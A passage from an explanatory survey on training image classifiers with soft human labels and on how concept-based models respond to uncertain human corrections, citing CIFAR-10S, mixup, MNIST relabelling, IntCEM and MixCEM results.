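The researchers trained models on 7,000 images and varied the labels of only 900, leaving the rest with hard labels. They tested the models on 3,000 other images with CIFAR-10H labels. Their measure of generalization was cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to classes that people considered plausible:

cross-entropy = −Σ (probability in the human label) × ln(model's probability)

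For an image with a label of 51% cat and 49% dog, a model that gives 99% and 1% scores 2.26, while one that gives 51% and 49% scores 0.69. They also measured calibration, and robustness to an attack that alters each image slightly to cause errors. Lower is better in every column:

| Labels for the 900 images | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Loss after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 2.026 | 0.277 | 15.46 |
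| Equal probability for all ten classes | 1.599 | 0.203 | 10.20 |
| CIFAR-10H, averaged | 1.325 | 0.201 | 8.75 |
| CIFAR-10S, averaged | 1.369 | 0.203 | 8.87 |
| CIFAR-10H, one person at a time | 1.293 | 0.194 | 8.58 |
| CIFAR-10S, one person at a time | 1.281 | 0.184 | 8.41 |

In the last two rows, the model learned from one randomly chosen annotator's label each time it saw an image. This does not change the target on average, because the average loss over individual labels equals the loss on the averaged label. Sampling labels this way only adds variety during training, which seems to help. With this method, six people who gave probabilities were about as useful as 51 who gave single answers. The small lead for CIFAR-10S in cross-entropy is well within the margin of error.

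The second row weakens the case for human labels. Equal probabilities contain no information about the image, yet they improved cross-entropy about two-thirds as much as averaged CIFAR-10S labels did, with the same calibration error. Label smoothing, an automatic method that takes 5% of the probability from each hard label and spreads it evenly over all the classes, did better still. It scored 1.368 on cross-entropy and beat both human datasets on calibration (0.175) and robustness (6.97). The comparison is not quite even, because label smoothing softened every training label instead of only 900.

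Collins and colleagues reply that smoothing treats "ship" and "dog" as equally likely labels for an image of a deer, whereas people's labels show which mistakes are plausible. On 100 held-out CIFAR-10S labels, cross-entropy (lower is better) was 2.355 with human labels and 2.674 with smoothing, though the margins of error overlap. A developer who only wants a less overconfident classifier can probably get one without asking people how unsure they are.

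### When there are only one or two annotators

Asking people for probabilities helps more when fewer people label each image. In the master's dissertation *Improving Machine Learning Systems by Eliciting and Incorporating Additional Human Knowledge*, Collins (2022) reports a cross-entropy of 1.49 with soft labels from two people per image and 1.71 with hard labels. With one person per image, the figures were 1.58 and 2.17.

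A single vote can't show doubt, and two votes can only produce a label of 100% or 50/50. If 70% of the public would call an image a cat and 30% a dog, two random people will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and their pooled label will then show no doubt. Someone who gives probabilities can express doubt alone.

Soft labels are also more useful when labelled images are scarce, while hard labels are good enough for very large datasets, according to *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022), by Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues including Collins, Bhatt and Weller. They count how many comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z" a model could recover from a set of labels. By their formulas, one labelled image from each of 100 classes yields 19,800 comparisons with hard labels and 990,000 with complete soft labels, out of about 3.9 million. They assume that a soft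 label over 100 classes costs about 100 times as much as a hard one.

### The cost in time

Participants in the CIFAR-10S study took a median of 32 seconds per image, while CIFAR-10H annotators took about 1.8. Six soft labels therefore take 192 seconds, and 51 hard labels take about 92. The method needs fewer annotators but more total time, which Collins and colleagues acknowledge as a significant limitation. The single-annotator results also look less impressive when time is counted, since annotators can give about 18 hard labels in 32 seconds.

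Using fewer annotators matters when few people can do the job. A hospital with three specialists in a rare disease can't get 51 opinions. Someone with impaired sight who teaches an app to recognise their own belongings may be the only person who can label them. But specialists' time is expensive, and the study tested members of the public on everyday objects. Ruling out classes one by one would also be impractical if there were hundreds of them.

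A shorter questionnaire might solve much of the problem. The researchers tried ignoring the percentages and giving half the probability to each of the two classes a person named. Cross-entropy was 1.300, against 1.281 with all the information, and calibration was slightly better. They estimate that collecting these answers from six people would take 77 seconds per image, less time than collecting the 51 hard labels. They still conclude that the percentages help, but the difference on this test is within the margin of error, so much of the benefit may come from naming a plausible second class. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) similarly proposes adding a single extra piece of information to each hard label, on the grounds that people find it hard to give accurate probabilities.

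### How people see blended images

Mixup, a popular training method, automatically creates new images and labels by blending two images and blending their labels in the same proportion. A picture that is 75% horse and 25% ship gets the label 75% horse and 25% ship. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) tested whether these labels match what people see in the blended images.

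The researchers told 81 people which two classes each image combined and asked them to guess the proportions and state their confidence. The typical guess for an even blend was about even, but across all the blends the guesses followed an S-shaped curve instead of the straight line used in mixup. For some images, the guesses were far off. People judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird. In a small follow-up, eight people who could choose any of the ten classes put 38.3% of their probability on classes that were in neither original image.

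The researchers then trained models on 7,000 ordinary images plus 2,070 blends with different labels:

| Labels for the blends | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No blends | 2.02 | 0.28 |
| Mixup's own labels | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| People's average guesses | 1.78 | 0.24 |
| People's guesses, softened by their confidence | 1.48 | 0.19 |

Replacing mixup's labels with people's guesses made the models worse. The guesses beat mixup only when the researchers also used people's confidence, spreading more of a label over all ten classes when people were less sure. The researchers tuned the amount of spreading to get good results, but they didn't test mixup's own labels softened by a fixed amount. Some of the gain may therefore come from softening alone, as it did with label smoothing. Mixup normally makes new blends throughout training, and when used that way it reached a cross-entropy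 of 1.15 without any human judgments.

### Doubt or corrected mistakes?

Collecting new labels can correct mistakes in a dataset as well as capture people's uncertainty. If an image is labelled a frog but most new annotators see a cat, their soft label does both. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects by training models on the original labels, on the new majority answer as a hard label, and on the full soft label.

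Their images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and synthetic digits that a model had generated to be ambiguous. About six people per image answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The researchers avoided percentages because people tend to be poor at giving them. The new majority differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the synthetic ones. Accuracy for LeNet, the best of their three small models, was as follows, with the new majority answer counted as correct:

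| Test images | Original labels | New majority | New soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, annotators agreed | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| MNIST, annotators disagreed | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Synthetic, annotators agreed | 77.7% | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| Synthetic, annotators disagreed | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% |

Soft labels produced the whole gain on MNIST, where few labels needed correcting. On the synthetic digits that people agreed about, correcting labels accounted for about 15 of the 19 points gained. Soft labels still added about four points on synthetic digits, whether or not people agreed about them.

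The original synthetic labels were also soft, but a model generated them. LeNet scored 88% on the disputed synthetic images when the researchers compared its predictions with those labels, and 56% when they used people's answers instead. At least for this dataset, the model's labels were a poor substitute for human uncertainty.

Soft labels affected the models' probabilities more than their accuracy. Pavlovic and colleagues measured how far these probabilities were from the spread of people's answers using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. On disputed MNIST images, KL divergence was 2.21 with original labels, 1.66 with majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports that replacing hard labels with soft ones reduced KL divergence by an average of 32% across three image and language datasets, with equal or better accuracy.

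This measures agreement with people, who can be wrong, although Pavlovic and colleagues describe it as better calibration. Learning from people's uncertainty also may not help human oversight much. A confidence display is most useful when people can do better on the cases the model finds hard, but a model that learns to be unsure where people are unsure will tend to flag cases that people find hard too. None of these experiments had people use the trained models to make decisions.

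The results also suggest that some of the earlier gains came from corrected labels. Peterson and colleagues and the CIFAR-10S study both compared soft labels with the original hard ones, but neither tested hard labels based on the new majority answers. Corrected labels are more likely to explain the gains for CIFAR-10S, because people had disagreed about most of its images, and its annotators' first choice matched the original label only about 84% of the time. The comparison between CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-10H is less affected by this problem, since both use new human answers. Pavlovic and colleagues also support the claim that about six annotators per image can be enough, though they warn against assuming the same for medical images or language.

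## What happens when an uncertain person corrects a model?

A correction from an unsure person usually helps a model less than one from someone who is certain and right, and sometimes turns the model's correct answer into a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels makes models better at using such corrections, but only partly solves the problem. Most of the evidence comes from concept-based models, which let a person correct one feature of a case instead of the whole answer.

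### How a concept intervention works

A concept bottleneck model first estimates features that a person can understand, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a lesion, and then computes its prediction from those estimates alone. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a lesion can replace its estimate, a step called a concept intervention, and the model then recomputes the diagnosis.

Suppose a model uses two concepts, a for a lung lesion and b for fluid in the lungs, and computes the probability of a disease like this:

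probability = sigmoid(4a + 2b − 3), where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

The model estimates that a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. The doctor corrects only a:

| Doctor's view of the lesion | Value of a | 4a + 2b − 3 | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| Certainly present | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 70% likely | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Certainly absent | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |

If the software accepts only "present" or "absent", a doctor who is 70% sure of "present" has to choose between predictions of 0.88 and 0.12. Entering 0.7 is better, but not quite the same as weighting the two predictions by their probabilities, which would give 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.65.

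A bottleneck model loses everything in the image that its concepts don't cover. A concept embedding model keeps some of it. For each concept, it computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability p:

representation = p × (list for "present") + (1 − p) × (list for "absent")

An intervention changes p, but the lists still carry other information from the image, which matters when the concepts are incomplete. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify bird species with only a quarter of the usual concepts. The concept embedding model was right 74% of the time, compared with 56% for the ordinary bottleneck model.

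Researchers usually test interventions by copying the correct concept values from a dataset into the model. In effect, they assume that the person is always certain and correct. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when that assumption fails.

### Simulated doubt

Their first dataset, UMNIST, combines small images of handwritten zeros and ones into sets of ten. The concepts are the ten digits, and the task is to count the ones. A setting called δ controls how unsure the simulated person is. This person rates a true 1 between 1 − δ and 1, and a true 0 between 0 and δ. At δ = 0.4, a 1 might get 0.65 and a 0 might get 0.3. The researchers also blend each digit with the opposite one in the same proportion, so that the image is as ambiguous as its label.

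Models trained on labels with no uncertainty gained much less from corrections as δ rose, especially concept embedding models at a δ of 0.6. Training with moderate uncertainty, at a δ of 0.2 or 0.4, made uncertain corrections more useful, but training with too much uncertainty did harm. Collins and colleagues found a similar pattern on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where the model used 13 concepts to decide whether a scan was free of abnormalities.

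The drop on UMNIST can occur even when the corrections contain enough information to identify every digit. As long as δ is below 0.5, every true 1 gets a rating above 0.5 and every true 0 gets one below it, so rounding the corrections would recover all the digits. At δ = 0.6, one rating in six is on the wrong side of 0.5, and in those cases the simulated person is mistaken as well as unsure.

CheXpert also has real "uncertain" marks on about 5% of its annotations. Corrections were less useful when the researchers treated these marks as "absent" than when they gave them a value above zero, because the model could no longer distinguish doubt from a definite "absent". Training on the marks made little difference. Some marks may reflect problems in extracting the labels rather than a doctor's doubt.

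### What does "probably" mean?

CUB, a standard dataset of bird photographs, covers 200 species and 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. Its original annotators, who were members of the public, marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The model required numbers, so Collins and colleagues had to guess what the annotators meant. They tried several probabilities for "probably", and the choice sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. Verbal labels caused a similar problem when members of the public misread the climate panel's "very likely".

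The results also depended on which options the doubt covered. Suppose there are ten possible wing colours, and someone says that a wing is "probably" blue, which the developer takes to mean 70%. If the doubt is broad, blue gets 70% and each of the other nine colours gets 30%, as though the wing had 3.4 colours on average. If the doubt is narrow, only the plausible options get any probability. For example, a person might be sure that a beak isn't rounded but be split 70/30 between "dagger-shaped" and "pointed". Assuming broad doubt could make corrections much less useful, probably because it made people seem less sure than they were.

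Corrections worked much better when the researchers used the average of all annotations for a species instead of one person's answers. But a person looking at a photograph can't supply that average, because it includes features the photograph may not show, such as the colour of the tail, and because finding it requires knowing the species, which the model is supposed to identify.

### Asking for probabilities directly

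The researchers built an interface called UElic to find out what people mean. It shows a photograph and the options for one group of concepts. The person selects the plausible options and drags a bar to give each one a probability. The researchers recruited 89 people online, who each described two birds on all 28 groups. The dataset, CUB-S, has 4,984 annotations.

Most of these people seemed reasonably well calibrated when the researchers compared their answers with the original labels averaged over each species, though a few were very poorly calibrated. But options that are easy to rule out make the calibration scores look better. If someone correctly gives 0% to 90 unlikely options and is off by 30 percentage points on the 10 plausible ones, their expected calibration error is only 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

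On average, people understated small probabilities and overstated large ones. Collins and colleagues suggest that people saved effort by leaving out some plausible options and rounding high probabilities up to 100%. The interface probably caused errors too, since many answers were 50%, where the bars started.

The researchers then used these answers to correct concept embedding models. In one test, an idealised procedure was given the true species and each person's answers in advance, and always chose the most helpful correction available. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but the last corrections lowered it. Some answers changed a wrong prediction of the species to the right one, and others did the opposite. Training the models on the uncertainty recorded in the original CUB labels reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

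People in this study described the birds without seeing any predictions, and the researchers later fed their answers to the models, so nobody corrected a model directly. Participants had to describe every feature, even hidden ones, whereas a person using a real tool could leave the model's estimate alone. They were also crowdworkers rather than bird experts, and about half the photographs were ones that the models had consistently got wrong. Experts who could choose what to correct might do less harm, although the difficult photographs also gave people more mistakes to fix.

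### When should a system discount a correction?

Collins said in the University of Cambridge's *How sure is sure?*, a news article about the study, that researchers still have to work out when to rely on the model and when to rely on the person. A standard intervention avoids this question by discarding the model's estimate. In the X-ray example, the model put the probability of a lesion at 20% and the doctor put it at 70%. If they had independent evidence, and a lesion was as likely as not to begin with, Bayes' rule would combine their odds:

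(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 0.58, or a probability of 37%

The probability of disease would then be 0.37 instead of 0.69. In practice, the doctor and the model look at the same scan, so this calculation would count some of the evidence twice. A system would need records of how often each is right and how often they make the same mistakes.

Records would also allow a simpler fix. If a doctor who says "certain" is right 90% of the time, the system can enter 0.9 instead of 1, which lowers the probability of disease from 0.88 to 0.83. Collins and colleagues propose learning such adjustments from a few of each person's answers, but they did not test this.

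Collins and colleagues argue that forcing people to claim certainty may be worse than asking them for poorly calibrated probabilities, especially when nobody could be certain, as when a tail is hidden. The CheXpert result offers some support, since corrections were less useful when doubt was recorded as a "no". A system can also let people skip the question, which avoids both false certainty and a poor estimate.

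A model could instead be trained to defer to a person when the person is more likely than the model to be right. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda et al., 2025) extends this approach from whole cases to single concepts. Its model learns when to defer from examples of people's answers, and a penalty reduces how often it defers. For one photograph of a sparrow, it deferred on five of 112 concepts, including the bird's partly hidden underparts, and the answers corrected its prediction of the species.

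When the researchers simulated people whose answers reflected the original annotators' doubts, however, models that could ask about concepts did no better across all of CUB than models that could only defer the final answer. Asking more selectively can prevent some harm, but it can't make up for people who know little more than the model.

### Training models to use corrections

Ordinary concept-based models may respond poorly even to accurate corrections, because they rarely receive any during training. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins, Weller and colleagues, 2023) introduces IntCEM, a method that simulates corrections during training. IntCEM also trains the model to select the next concept for a person to check, and it penalises wrong answers more heavily after more corrections. With the usual setting, the penalty for a mistake after six corrections is about 1.8 (1.1⁶)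 times the penalty for a mistake before any corrections.

Without corrections, IntCEM was about as accurate on CUB as an ordinary concept embedding model (78% against 79%). After simulated human corrections to about a quarter of the concepts, chosen at random, its accuracy rose by roughly 10% and it beat every alternative Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried. But these corrections were always right. When the researchers deliberately entered wrong values, a handful drastically reduced its accuracy, and the drop was larger when the model chose which concepts to ask about. Ordinary concept embedding models had tolerated errors somewhat better, so training a model to rely on corrections also made it more vulnerable to wrong ones. The researchers left human uncertainty to future work.

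Corrections can also fail because the input is unusual. In a 2025 study, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added noise to images and found that correct interventions then helped concept embedding models much less. The noise alters the lists of numbers that these models compute from the image, and those numbers still influence the answer even after someone has corrected every concept. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

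Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed representation, learned from the training data, and adds a part that depends on the image. The size of this second part depends on how sure the model is about the concept:

representation = fixed part + (1 − entropy of p) × image-dependent part

When the model's predicted probability is 50%, the entropy is 1 bit and the image-dependent part disappears. At 90%, the entropy is 0.47 bits and about half of that part remains. On noisy images from an animal dataset with few concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% better than that of a standard concept embedding model. MixCEM may not help when noise also makes a feature unrecognisable to the expert, who then can't correct it. The method uses the model's uncertainty but assumes that the person is right.

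Much of the work from 2026 also assumes that corrections are right. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, defines an intervention as overwriting a prediction with its true value. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a correction raises a concept's score without replacing it. A mild increase gave the best balance between fixing wrong answers and preserving right ones. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well this would work with an unsure person. Still, a smaller adjustment is one plausible way to treat a doubtful correction.

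Other recent work deals with uncertainty in the concepts themselves. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that developers now often get concept labels from language models, because experts are expensive, and then treat those labels as certain. It proposes measuring the labels' uncertainty and using it in training. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) estimates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately for each concept. It recommends collecting more data when epistemic uncertainty is high and sending cases to a person when aleatoric uncertainty is high. But its aleatoric estimate closely tracks disagreement between annotators, so the reviewer would receive the cases on which people already disagree.

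### What people change when they have the choice

Two recent studies let people intervene on a working model. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants were much less likely to change a concept when the model had identified it correctly (odds ratio 0.19). Among those who intervened at least once, a typical participant did so in an estimated 35% of trials when the model was wrong and 10% when it was right. Participants therefore chose what to correct better than chance, but they left most of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

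*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) looked at why people intervened. Only about half of the experts' interventions corrected errors, and the rest adjusted features. Lay participants with an accurate model also mostly made adjustments, apparently to understand how the model worked. A doctor might likewise mark a lesion as present just to see how the diagnosis changes. A system that learned from every edit would then record beliefs the doctor never held, so it needs to distinguish corrections from exploratory edits.

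### From concepts to conversation

Collins's doctoral thesis, *The Study and Design of Human-AI Thought Partnerships* (2025), concludes that training on soft labels makes concept-based models more robust, but that the models still don't make good use of uncertain feedback. It also finds a trade-off in how much detail to request. With a coarse answer such as "probably", the developer has to guess what number it stands for, and the result can depend heavily on that guess. But asking about too many possibilities can obscure the useful information. The earlier CIFAR-10S study suggests asking for an intermediate amount of detail, since naming a second plausible class worked nearly as well there as giving full percentages.

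The thesis then moves to conversational AI, where a person can explain a doubt in a sentence instead of setting a bar. It contributes a platform for testing models in conversations about mathematics, and some early computational models of how people reason about new problems. The larger aim is to build "thought partners", AI systems that reason together with people.

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, including Bhatt and Weller, set out what this would require. They want a system that understands the person, that the person can understand, and that shares with the person an adequate understanding of the world. Drawing on cognitive science, they propose giving the system an explicit model of its partner's beliefs and goals. In the X-ray example, such a system might infer that a doctor who says "certain" tends to round up, or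 that the doctor is asking a question rather than making a correction. The paper is a perspective article and doesn't test whether such a system would use uncertain feedback better than existing ones.

Collins, Wong and colleagues, in *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines* (2026), extend the proposal to collaborations that last for months or years. They note that close collaborators develop their own vocabulary, while most cognitive models of communication allow only a fixed set of phrases. A system that worked with one doctor for a year might learn what that doctor means by "probably", which the developers of a CUB model have to guess. They report no experiment on this. They also warn that a system that thinks too much like its user may add little, while one that makes up for the user's weaknesses may be too unpredictable for the user to know when to rely on it.
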